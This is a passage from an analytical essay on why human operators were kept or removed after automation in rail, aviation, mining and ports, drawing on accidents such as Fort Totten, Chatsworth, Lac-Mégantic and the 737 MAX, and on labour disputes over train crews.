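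Vantuono (2025) reports in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* that automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, to the Yellow and Green Lines on 23 May 2025 and to the other three lines on 15 June. The suspension had lasted about fifteen and a half years on the Red Line and almost sixteen on the last three lines. Leon (2025) reports in *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the first time* that automatic driving cut eight minutes from a trip along the whole Red Line. Operators still watch the track and take over in bad weather.

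The crash also led to stricter oversight. Investigators had criticised Metro's regulators as weak, and in 2012 Congress required states to set up independent safety agencies for their transit systems. In April 2025, Washington's new agency refused to let Metro extend automatic driving beyond the Red Line because too many trains were overshooting their stations (Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025)). It approved the other lines after Metro updated software and checked that operators were following the rules. Overruns rose again on the last three lines, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations and the Safety of the WMATA Rail* (2026).

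Automation continued elsewhere after the crash. Honolulu opened a driverless line in 2023, while Washington's operators were still driving by hand. Washington now has a plan, costing nearly $1 billion, that could take operators out of Red Line cabs as early as 2033.

### Chatsworth, 2008

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (2010) found that the signals had worked and that the engineer (train driver) had been sending text messages. It also found that automatic braking would have prevented the collision.

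Five weeks after the crash, a new law required automatic braking, known as positive train control, on lines that carry passengers and on busy freight lines that carry certain poisonous materials. An onboard computer monitors the train's position and the signals ahead, calculates the train's stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the engineer has not done so in time. The system cannot prevent most collisions with cars at level crossings or with people on the track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

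Congress was already moving towards requiring automatic braking on trains before the Chatsworth crash, which is often cited as an accident that forced automation on an industry. A member of the safety board wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013) that the board had been asking for such systems since 1970. In 2002 a freight crew missed a signal and hit a train on the same commuter railway. Investigators blamed the lack of automatic braking then too, according to METRO Magazine's *Positive train control urged in NTSB report on 2002 crash* (2003), but no law followed. By the time of the Chatsworth crash, the House and the Senate had each passed a version of a rail safety bill. *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (Peterman, 2008) lists a deadline for automatic braking among the bill's main provisions. The crash probably helped the bill pass and made the deadline harder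 to weaken. Congress later extended the deadline anyway, and the railways did not finish installing the systems until the end of 2020.

The engineers stayed because the new system could stop a train at a red signal but could not drive it or deal with a breakdown. The safety board also wanted cameras pointed at the crew, since managers had no good way to catch someone using a phone in a closed cab.

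### Lac-Mégantic, 2013

Late on 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Nantes, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to power the train's air brakes. After he had gone, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put it out and shut off the engine, so the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled about seven miles into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed at 65 mph. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

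Investigators estimated that the Lac-Mégantic train had needed at least 17 hand brakes. But the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, including the locomotive's poor condition. A second crew member might have questioned the number of brakes or helped to set more, or might have followed the same bad habits. According to Occupational Health & Safety (2014), the board said it "could not be concluded" whether having a one-person crew contributed to the failure to secure the train.

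Within three weeks of the accident, more than a year before the final report, Canada's transport department ordered railways to put at least two people on any train carrying dangerous goods. In the United States, supporters of two-person crews used the accident to argue for a similar rule. The Canadian order was a defensible precaution, especially as the country had no specific rules for one-person trains. *Backgrounder*, by the Canadian member of parliament Elizabeth May, reproduces the board's warning that such trains might therefore run without all the necessary protections. But nobody had shown that a second person would have prevented the disaster. The board recommended additional physical defences against runaway trains.

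### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot lost reliable readings and disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

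The pilots had been flying by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly ever practised. The stall warning was also confusing, because it went silent when the measured speed fell very low and sounded again when the nose came down. Lowering the nose was correct, but it seemed to cause the stall. Regulators had airlines replace the speed sensors and later required more training in stall recovery, which was in line with Bainbridge's advice. They did not ask for a machine to take over from the pilots when the autopilot disconnected.

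The 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. It used only one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. When the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know it existed.

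Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020 after Boeing had changed MCAS rather than removing it. MCAS now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts once instead of repeatedly, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also had to practise in a simulator.

### Whether control followed blame

| Accident | First failure | Change in control | Did control follow blame? |
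|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Metro | Equipment lost track of a train | Operators drove by hand for over 15 years, but the machine still set their speed limits | Partly |
| Chatsworth | The engineer passed a red signal | A machine can now brake; the engineer does the rest | Partly |
| Lac-Mégantic | The engineer set too few hand brakes | Canada required a second person on some trains | No |
| Air France 447 | Sensors froze, then the pilots stalled the aircraft | Pilots got more training | No |
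| 737 MAX | Software trusted a faulty sensor | Pilots can overpower the software | Yes |

None of these accidents directly led to a machine replacing a human operator. The operators at Three Mile Island kept their jobs and received better training after investigators criticised their actions. Machine failures do not always lead to a return to manual work. For example, brokers did not go back to executing orders by hand after the software failure at Knight Capital.

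Five famous accidents are too few to establish a rule, and deciding who or what was to blame is partly a matter of choice. In the Washington accident, equipment failed, but managers had neglected a test that would have found the fault. Anyone who wants to show that blame determines who gets control afterwards can usually find a cause in the official report that fits and call it the main one.

### Organised defenders

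A second explanation is that accidents mostly strengthen whichever arrangement organised groups already defend. Lac-Mégantic fits well because rail unions already wanted two-person crews and the accident gave them a powerful argument, although the investigators had not found that crew size mattered. Air France 447 also fits, since pilots' unions, airlines and manufacturers could all accept more training.

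The other accidents fit this explanation less well. Railways were well organised and objected to the cost of automatic braking, but they only delayed it. Boeing had strong reasons to defend MCAS but had to change it. At Washington Metro, automatic driving was the official policy and managers required operators to use it, but Metro abandoned it. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because almost any outcome has some organised group in favour of it.

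How quickly officials can act probably explains more. After an accident, they need a remedy they can order soon and use with existing equipment. Metro could tell its operators to drive by hand, Canada could tell railways to add a crew member, and Boeing could rewrite a program without redesigning the aircraft. Building a machine to replace the operator takes much longer, so it is rarely an option. Automatic braking took twelve years to install, but by 2008 its supporters had spent decades preparing the case for it, and Congress had a bill ready. In this account, defenders matter mainly because they have a proposal ready when the accident happens.

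### Harms that operators prevent

As at refineries, accident records leave out the harm that operators prevent, which can make removing operators look safer than it is.

Removing operators reduces accidents only if they cause more than they prevent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a railway's automatic system fails dangerously 20 times a year. Operators catch 18 of these failures and miss two, which become accidents. They also cause three accidents themselves. Removing them would raise the yearly total from five to 20. Someone reading the accident records might instead expect it to fall to two, because 60% of the recorded accidents are due to human error and the 18 that operators prevented are not recorded.

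Washington Metro had a case of this four years before Fort Totten. On 7 June 2005, the system stopped detecting a stationary train in a tunnel near Rosslyn station and did not stop the train behind it. The second train's operator saw the danger and stopped about 50 feet short. That train then moved up into the same faulty section, and the system stopped detecting it too. The operator of a third train stopped about 20 feet behind it.

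The first operator reported a problem with speed commands. About an hour and a half later, a Metro engineer working on a different fault overheard someone mention the emergency braking, which was the only reason Metro's engineers learned how serious the problem was. They then found the faulty section, and old data later showed that it had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988. Metro developed a better test for such faults, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed after Fort Totten knew about it. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that using the test would have exposed the fault there before anyone died.

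The night before the 737 MAX crash in Indonesia, the flight-control software MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft on another flight. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. Their written report described some of the symptoms but didn't say that they had needed to switch off the motor, and the next crew took off without knowing this.

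In both cases, people prevented an accident, but the same kind of failure killed a later crew. The difference was partly luck, because the operators at Rosslyn could see the train ahead in time and the one at Fort Totten could not. Operators would look useless against this fault if we counted only the fatal accident, and dependable if we counted only the near misses.

A few studies have tried to measure what operators prevent. NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook et al., 2019) uses an earlier estimate that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Over ten years and 244 million departures, that comes to about 49 million malfunctions, or roughly 157,000 for every accident attributed to human error. Pilots prevent far fewer accidents than this ratio suggests, because most malfunctions would not have caused a crash and automatic systems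 could have handled some of the others.

Waymo produced a better estimate for its self-driving cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. Whenever the driver took over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the drivers had not stepped in. By this estimate, the drivers prevented about 62% of the 47 contacts.

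The result depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. It also concerns test drivers, whose whole job was to watch for faults. An operator who has watched a reliable machine for ten years may catch fewer. But the result allows the harms that people prevented to be compared with those that occurred, which accident reports cannot do. It also let Waymo judge how serious the prevented collisions would have been. The company expected none of the 47 to cause life-threatening injuries, and it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public the same month it published the figures.

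## Railways and the bargaining power of train crews

The 2013 Lac-Mégantic derailment strengthened the case for two-person train crews, which rail unions already wanted. People often say unions are also why most trains still have a driver. A train follows a fixed track, so driving one looks easier to automate than driving a car, and some cities have had driverless metros since the early 1980s. Train crews also have unusual bargaining power, because a strike stops service at once and a railway can't stockpile journeys beforehand.

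Union power explains why some second crew members stayed on trains long after machines had taken over their main task. It explains much less about drivers, whose jobs have depended more on the cost of rebuilding old lines and on who else uses the track.

### Four grades of automation

Railway engineers divide train automation into four grades.

| Grade | What the machine does | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|
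| 1 | Enforces speed limits and stops the train at red signals | A driver, who does everything else |
| 2 | Also accelerates, brakes and stops at stations | A driver, who watches the track, starts the train and usually works the doors |
| 3 | Also starts the train and runs it with nobody watching the track from a cab | An attendant, who may work the doors and takes over in an emergency |
| 4 | Everything, including the doors and the first response to a fault | No operating staff |

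The automatic braking that American railways installed after Chatsworth is roughly grade 1, and Washington Metro's automatic driving is grade 2. Grade 4 trains run unattended, but humans are not removed from the operation, because controllers still watch the trains from elsewhere.

A driverless metro must track the position of every train at all times. Older lines, such as Washington's, detect trains with electrical circuits in the track. On many newer lines, each train measures its own position by counting wheel turns, corrects the count at fixed beacons and sends the result by radio. A central computer then transmits to the train behind a limit on how far it may go. At 60 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop, so with a 50-metre margin it can safely follow 190 metres behind the train in front.

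The doors require the train to stop at an exact position. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1 a new beginning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the train's doors line up with a second set along the platform edge. Both sets open once the train has stopped, and a timer closes them. The train can't leave until sensors confirm that every door is shut.

Platform doors also keep most people off the track. Nuremberg's driverless lines instead use sensors beside the platform, which stop approaching trains if someone falls onto the track. When a train stops automatically on either kind of line, a controller checks the cameras, talks to passengers through loudspeakers and sends staff to deal with the cause.

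UITP, the International Association of Public Transport, calls automation the option to choose for new lines. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km of driverless (grade 4) lines in 2023. That was only 9% of the world's metro length, compared with 6% in an older UITP count in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. UITP expected the total to exceed 3,400 km by 2030. A more recent figure of over 2,300 km, in Railway Pro's *Study*, comes from a subsidiary of the company that runs the Paris metro and may not cover the same kinds of line.

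### How Paris converted Line 1

Line 1 of the Paris metro opened in 1900 and is one of the city's busiest. Its trains had run automatically between stations since the 1970s, with a driver to start them and work the doors, so converting the line to driverless operation took it from grade 2 to grade 4 automation.

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, automated Line 1 mainly to relieve overcrowding and delays. People on the track or blocking the doors caused 72% of the line's delays, according to Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. Rail Engineer reports that RATP's board approved the project in April 2004 on the city highways authority's condition that the work not interrupt the trains.

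RATP reinforced the old platforms and fitted the doors at night, but *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020), by CLEARSY, a supplier to the project, also describes closures of whole sections at times such as Sunday mornings, with buses replacing trains. The first driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011 and shared the line with trains that had drivers for about a year. The whole project cost about €600 million, including new trains.

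The platforms and the drivers' new working conditions were the hardest parts of RATP's conversion to driverless trains, according to Rail Engineer. RATP kept the displaced drivers on its payroll, moving many to other lines and training some to supervise the driverless trains from the control centre. The long preparation also gave older drivers time to retire. In the earlier rule for when removing operators pays, the deal raised the cost of conversion (C) and delayed some of the wage savings (W).

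Even so, RATP expected a net gain. A presentation published by ALAMYS (2012), the Latin American metro association, forecast a 30% lower cost per carriage-kilometre and a return in under ten years on the added investment, which excludes equipment that RATP would have had to replace anyway. Community of Metros reported expectations of 4% faster journeys and a 20% shorter minimum gap between trains. The gap did fall from 105 seconds to 85, which raises the theoretical limit from 34 trains an hour to 42.

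Some of these gains came from the platform doors and the new signalling, and RATP could have achieved them with drivers still in the cabs. Others depended on removing the drivers. RATP can now add trains within an hour when a concert or football match ends, instead of planning drivers' shifts months ahead. During the December 2019 strikes against pension reform, Line 1 ran while most of the metro was closed. The drivers' union had bargained for its members' jobs, but the conversion permanently reduced its power to stop the trains.

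RATP later automated Line 4 for about €480 million, according to RailTech's *Paris metro line 4 fully embraces automation*. Strong unions therefore did not stop RATP from removing drivers from two old and busy lines.

### Why London kept its drivers

London has strong rail unions too, and trains on its Victoria line have run automatically, with a driver in the cab, since 1968. In 2020, as the government considered making driverless trains a condition of emergency funding, Transport for London (TfL) estimated the cost of converting the rest of the network. Someone leaked the estimate to the drivers' union, ASLEF.

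TfL put the capital cost at over £7 billion and the net cost at £5.6 billion after savings and extra revenue, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Autonomous London Underground network too costly, states leaked TfL report*. The gains would have covered only about a fifth of the capital cost. The Independent reported that every train would still have needed a member of staff on board, so the trains would have run at grade 3 and TfL would have saved far less in wages than Paris did.

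Much of the cost came from the stations. Trains and platforms in Paris were at similar heights all along Line 1, while in London the height and the gap vary from station to station, according to NRI Digital. TfL's *Platform Edge Doors* estimates a cost of £371 million for the Central line alone, or about £3.5 million for each of its 107 platforms. The doors account for only £145 million of this. Levelling and strengthening the platforms would cost £181 million, and the rest would go on moving existing equipment.

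*Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) summarises the rest of TfL's reasoning. Most of the benefit of an upgrade comes from automatic driving with a driver still in the cab, which is cheaper than removing the driver, and passengers could have platform doors and level boarding without a driverless train. The harbour ferry also got most of the benefit from the cheaper step.

ASLEF's organiser Finn Brennan called driverless Tube trains an "ideological obsession" in City AM's *Driverless Tube trains would cost £7bn, report shows*. The union had an interest in publicising the report, but TfL had written it. TfL had reasons to avoid a fight with the unions and may have been cautious in its estimates, but only an error of billions of pounds would have reversed the result. By March 2024 TfL had dropped the study that the government had required, according to Time Out's *TfL has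 officially axed plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024).

The plan for driverless trains in London failed because it cost too much, before it reached the unions, which would certainly have fought it. In Paris, where the costs were lower, similar opposition led to a negotiated deal.

### Main lines and the ore trains of Western Australia

Main lines are harder to automate than metros. Fast passenger trains share the track with slow freight trains that brake differently. Roads cross it, and people, animals and fallen trees can reach it. One company may own the rails while a dozen others run trains on them, and each would have to fit compatible equipment before any could rely on it. AT&T faced the same problem of interdependence with its switchboards, but as a single owner it could plan the change.

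Better cameras would not prevent every collision, because trains take so long to stop. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs 1.4 km. If a driver or a camera first sees a car on the line 500 metres ahead, the train will still be doing about 130 km/h when it hits. Drivers are often valuable for what they do next, such as warning other trains, checking for damage and leading passengers to safety. *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026), from the European Union research programme Europe's Rail, sets a target of grade 4 automation that railways could adopt widely by 2030, but this is a goal for the technology and does not set a date for removing drivers.

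The mining company Rio Tinto runs long freight trains without drivers on open track. Its AutoHaul system carries iron ore from mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia to the coast, using trains about 2.4 km long on a network of about 1,700 km. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, some 1,500 km away. The first loaded driverless train ran in July 2018, and the system was in general use by the end of the year. The project finished several years late and cost US$940 million, against an original budget of US$518 million.

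Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains run on open track that crosses public roads, where the company installed cameras and better warning equipment. But Rio Tinto owns the track and the trains, sets the timetable, and carries no passengers. Shared ownership and mixed traffic therefore seem to be bigger obstacles to automating main lines than open track, although the comparison is imperfect because few people live near Rio Tinto's line.

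Removing drivers could save time as well as wages. Trains used to stop three times on a journey to change drivers, which took up more than an hour of a round trip of about 40 hours. Saving an hour allows about 2.5% more trips. If the railway limits how much ore the mines can ship, that is an extra 7.5 million tonnes a year on a base of 300 million. The drivers were also among the best paid in the world, partly because of their bargaining power, and high pay makes automation more attractive.

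Owning the track did not always lead a company to automate its trains. BHP and Fortescue ran similar ore railways in the same region, under the same laws, and both still used drivers when Rio Tinto's AutoHaul began.

### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

The strongest example of union power is the fireman on American diesel locomotives. On a steam engine, the fireman tended the fire, maintained the water level and watched the track on the side the engineer couldn't see. Diesels have no fire to tend, but in 1937, when they were still rare, the railways agreed with the union to keep a fireman on most of them. This cost little at first, but by 1960 diesels had replaced almost all the steam engines and the railways were paying tens of thousands of firemen.

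The unions said trains needed a second person in the cab to watch for signals and people on the track, fix faults on the move and take over if the engineer fell ill. The railways replied that a brakeman already rode in the cab on most freight trains and could keep watch, and that a safety pedal would stop the train if the engineer collapsed. A presidential commission sided with the railways in 1962 and recommended phasing out firemen in freight service and rail yards. A Canadian royal commission had reached a similar conclusion in 1958.

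The American unions rejected the recommendation. To prevent a national strike, Congress imposed arbitration in August 1963, the first time it had done so in peacetime. The arbitrators let the railways eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, mostly by not replacing people who left. The dispute resumed when the award expired, and the two sides did not settle it until 1972.

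Some states also required large crews by law. The railways challenged Arkansas's laws, and a lower court agreed that the extra people did not make trains safer. In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It found the evidence on safety conflicting and left the choice to legislators.

The usual rival explanations do not account well for why railways kept firemen. No machine was needed to do the fireman's main task, because the task no longer existed, and the saving from cutting the job was large and certain. Keeping watch had some value, but two official inquiries concluded that others could do it. Without the 1937 agreement and the threat of a strike, most of these jobs would probably have gone during the 1950s. Union power therefore delayed their removal by roughly ten to twenty years. The job still disappeared, and crews kept shrinking, from around five people in the 1960s to two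 in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

### Who closes the doors in Britain

In Britain, the second crew member on a passenger train is the guard, who traditionally checks that the doors are clear, closes them and signals the driver to leave. Under driver-only operation, the driver checks the doors with mirrors or cameras and closes them. British Rail introduced this in the 1980s, and by 2016 roughly a third of passenger trains ran that way.

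That year, Southern, which runs trains between London and the south coast, began turning its guards into "on-board supervisors". The supervisors would look after passengers but no longer work the doors, and trains could leave without them. The guards' union, the RMT, began a long series of strikes in April. In December, a strike by drivers in the ASLEF union stopped almost every Southern train for three days.

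The two sides drew on different kinds of safety evidence. The industry's safety board had found no extra risk when drivers worked the doors, and in January 2017 the rail regulator judged Southern's method safe as long as the equipment, procedures and training were good enough. The unions pointed out that train companies funded the safety board. ASLEF said that the driver of a 12-coach train might have only seconds to check 24 camera images. Each side could also point to accidents. In 2015 a driver-only train dragged a passenger along the platform at Hayes and Harlington, in west London. In 2011 a 16-year-old girl died in Liverpool after a guard signalled a train to leave while she was leaning against it.

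This evidence was mainly about the doors, but much of a guard's value comes from other work, such as helping a wheelchair user to board, dealing with a fight or leading people off a stranded train. A comparison of door accidents would not measure these benefits, or what passengers lose when strikes cancel their trains for months.

ASLEF settled with Southern in November 2017. Drivers would close the doors, as the company wanted, and receive a 28.5% pay rise over five years. The union largely won on staffing, since trains would run without a second, safety-trained person only in exceptional circumstances. Guards elsewhere did better. In Scotland, ScotRail agreed in 2016 that drivers would open the doors and guards would still close them. When train companies tried to include driver-only operation in a national pay offer in December 2022, the RMT rejected it, and the next offer left it out.

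Technology can't explain this difference between Southern and ScotRail, since driver-only trains had run on other British lines for thirty years. The threat of strikes explains it better, though the public's wish to see staff on trains probably helped the unions somewhat.

### The American two-person crew rule

American freight trains usually have an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the cars and deals with anything unusual. No federal rule required both until 2024. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed one in 2016, after the Lac-Mégantic derailment, and withdrew it in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and a new FRA rule took effect in June 2024.

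The rule requires two people by default but has many exceptions. If their trains carry no hazardous materials, smaller railways can start using one-person crews by notifying the FRA. They can also continue one-person operations that are at least two years old. The largest railways must submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two, the same burden of proof that airlines face.

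Six railways and two trade associations sued, saying that the FRA still had no data showing that a second person made trains safer. A study the railways commissioned from the consultancy Oliver Wyman also found no concrete evidence that a second person did so, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The FRA cited trains nearly three miles long, a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022, and research on how crew members catch each other's mistakes. It also listed eight safety tasks that conductors perform and automatic braking does not. In public comments, a former engineer described a conductor who ran onto the front of the locomotive and waved a small child off the track after the horn failed to work.

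On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. It held that a regulator may act before it has statistical proof, because waiting for proof would mean waiting for accidents to happen. The dissenting judge thought the FRA had not linked the rise in accidents to crew size, had not explained why it had changed its mind since 2019, and had not properly considered the cost.

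The dissent is more convincing about the accident figures. Nearly all of those trains already had two people on board, so the rise is little evidence of whether one-person crews would have more accidents. But the railways' evidence is weak too. As with the ferry, serious accidents are so rare that a few years' experience may not reveal a higher risk, and so few American trains run with one person that the lack of evidence of greater danger is not reassuring.

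Politics seems to have mattered more than either side's numbers. More than 98.5% of some 13,500 public comments supported the rule. The rule also followed a union campaign after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, Reuters reports, although that train had three people on board. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 to write a two-person requirement into law. President Trump backed it while seeking union support for the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The railways say the wider safety bill would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. Congress had not passed the bill by September, when it extended the existing transport law until 11 December to allow more time for talks, according to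 *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup* (Jeans-Gail, 2026).

Opponents of the rule argue that it will discourage new technology, as in the National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit upholds full crew railroad regulation*. It could, because a railway that must pay two people anyway gains less from a machine that does the work of one. If railways present good evidence for the special approvals and the FRA still refuses them, the rule protects jobs more than safety.

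### Signallers

Signallers lost far more workplaces than drivers did. In the 19th century, each signal box controlled a few miles of track, and a signaller pulled levers to move the signals and points (the movable rails at junctions). From the 1850s, engineers linked the levers so that no one could set two conflicting routes at once. This "interlocking" prevented many dangerous mistakes, but the signaller still made every decision.

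Electrical detection of trains and remotely controlled points then let one person manage a much longer stretch of track. The number of signal boxes in Britain fell from about 10,000 to some 800 by 2011, when the track's owner planned to replace nearly all of them with about a dozen control centres. Since the 1980s, computers in such centres have also set routes by comparing each train's position with the timetable.

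Railways still need signallers when trains can't follow the timetable. Suppose a late express with 400 passengers and a local train with 100 reach a junction together. Holding the express for three minutes adds 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay and holding the local for two adds 200, so a simple program sends the express first. But the local's driver may be close to the legal limit on working hours, and holding the train could force its cancellation, leaving hundreds of people further along waiting an hour. A signaller can find this out by telephone. Signallers also close a line when someone is on it and give drivers permission to pass a failed signal, so their work counts as operation by exception on the five-level scale.

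Union power doesn't explain this pattern. British signallers shut down much of the network in the summer of 1994, in a strike over pay for working with more productive equipment, yet signal boxes kept closing. American dispatchers, who do similar work, now need a federal certificate, but that rule came long after railways had centralised the work. Some legislators want to keep the rule, according to Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*.

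### How much unions explain

Unions have been most successful at keeping a second crew member, such as a fireman, guard or conductor. Employers could cut that job and save a full wage without building much, so a strike or a crew-size law was often the only serious obstacle. Removing the driver as well usually means rebuilding stations and signals first, and many such plans fail because of the cost, whether or not the union objects.

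New metro lines are often driverless and old ones usually are not, but this difference doesn't show whether crews' bargaining power or the cost of conversion kept drivers on the old lines. A new line has no drivers to displace, and platform doors are much cheaper when engineers design the station around them.

China is a better test because its workers have no independent unions and little legal protection for strikes, and it has built more metro lines than any other country. If unions were the main reason for keeping drivers, China should have removed nearly all its drivers. It has opened many driverless lines, but drivers still work on most of its network. Union resistance can't explain this, though lower wages may explain some of it, since they reduce the saving from automation.

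## Mines and container ports: control of the site

Rio Tinto began running driverless trucks in an Australian iron ore mine in 2008, ten years before its driverless ore trains entered service. A large haul truck carries more than 200 tonnes of rock from an excavator to a crusher or a waste dump, then returns for another load. It uses roads that the mining company built and that are closed to the public.

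The usual explanation for the drivers' removal is that one company controls the whole site. In the earlier rule for when removal pays, a closed site lowers the expected loss from accidents (A), because few people are there to be hit, and the cost of permission (P), because few outsiders have a say. It can also lower the cost of conversion (C), because one owner can change the roads, vehicles and rules together.

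Control of the site makes operators easier to remove, but the owner also needs a large saving. Container terminals are fenced and mapped, and each is usually run by one company, yet fewer than one in ten has automated its cranes or vehicles. The saving at ports is often small, and the workers who would lose their jobs can stop trade along a whole coast.

### How a driverless haul truck works

Surveyors first make a digital map of the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps. Each truck finds its position on the map by satellite, using corrections from a ground station that reduce the error from metres to centimetres. Central dispatch software chooses the truck's next destination, for example the excavator with the shortest queue. It then reserves a stretch of road ahead of the truck and keeps other driverless trucks out until the truck has passed.

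People still drive graders, water carts and pickup trucks on the same roads. Each carries a transmitter so that the software can keep the driverless trucks out of an exclusion zone around it. Radar and laser sensors on the driverless trucks detect anything that isn't on the map, such as a fallen rock. If a truck detects an obstacle, loses radio contact or can't determine its position accurately, it stops and waits for help, and the mine usually loses only some output.

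A mine's rules keep children out, so a driverless truck's software doesn't have to predict whether one is about to run into the road. This is why mining companies could use driverless trucks commercially when self-driving cars were still research projects.

### The jobs that ended and the jobs that moved

A truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers to cover all shifts and time off. Driverless haulage ends those jobs. Instead, a controller watches a whole fleet on screens and deals with any trucks that stop, while other staff update the map and recover broken-down trucks. Excavator operators mostly stay in the pit, where the rock is different with every scoop.

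Many of the control jobs are far from the mines. Rio Tinto supervises its trucks and ore trains from Perth, where BHP has a similar centre. Companies fly most Pilbara workers in and pay for their meals and beds, so remote control saves these costs as well as wages. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mines retraining workers for more digital jobs, but a fleet needs far fewer controllers than drivers. This is remote operation, but each controller supervises so many trucks that it comes close to removing human operators.

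### How many trucks, and what they gain

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. A year earlier China had 2,090 and Australia 1,024, according to Mining Technology, and in 2024 China had 562. The counts include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers.

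Even in Australia, most haul trucks have drivers. GlobalData's head of mining research, in another Mining Technology article, put the share that are autonomous or autonomous-ready at "well over 10%". The public can't enter the mines that kept drivers either, so site control alone doesn't explain which mines automated. Scale probably matters too, because an automated mine needs a map, a radio network and controllers whether it has five trucks or fifty. According to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026), the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, which averages to nearly 60 per site.

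Mine owners can sometimes convert existing trucks to run autonomously instead of buying new ones. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

Most of the evidence about savings also comes from the companies. Rio Tinto said that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, at around 15% lower cost for loading and hauling. That is nearly two extra hours a day, which is plausible because driverless trucks don't stop for meal breaks or shift changes. Another Pilbara miner, Fortescue, reported a 30% gain in productivity. Companies may have automated their most suitable mines first, and they had reasons to publicise good results, so other mines might gain less. Independent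 measurements are scarce. A good one would compare trucks with and without drivers on the same roads in the same months.

Rio Tinto said that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries since 2008. Injuries would fall somewhat even if driverless trucks crashed as often as trucks with drivers, because there is no driver inside to be hurt.

### Collisions on closed sites

Australian regulators have recorded several collisions. In August 2014 a driverless truck in Western Australia turned at an intersection into the path of a manned water cart. The truck detected the cart and braked, but too late. The state's mine safety regulator found the cart's driver had not known which way the truck would go. In February 2019 a driverless truck hit a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Fortescue said the autonomous system had not failed.

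The New South Wales regulator investigated a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in May 2019 between a semi-autonomous bulldozer and an excavator with a person in the cab. Fences would not have prevented this accident or the one with the water cart, because the people involved were supposed to be on the site. The owner has to control everyone's movements inside the site as well as who enters it.

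These cases don't show whether driverless trucks are more or less dangerous than trucks with drivers. Comparing them would require collisions per million working hours for both kinds, including minor collisions that a mine might not have to report.

### How an automated container terminal works

At a container terminal, a quay crane lifts each container off the ship. A vehicle takes it to the yard, where another crane stacks it. Days later, a crane loads it onto a lorry or a train.

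Machines most often take over the stacking. An automated stacking crane runs on rails above a block of containers, and software decides where each one goes. If containers are stacked five high and the next one needed is equally likely to be at any level, the crane must first move an average of two others out of the way. It can do some of this work the night before, by moving containers due out in the morning to the top. Lowering a container the last few inches onto a lorry is harder because the lorry may have stopped slightly out of place, so a person often guides the container down by camera.

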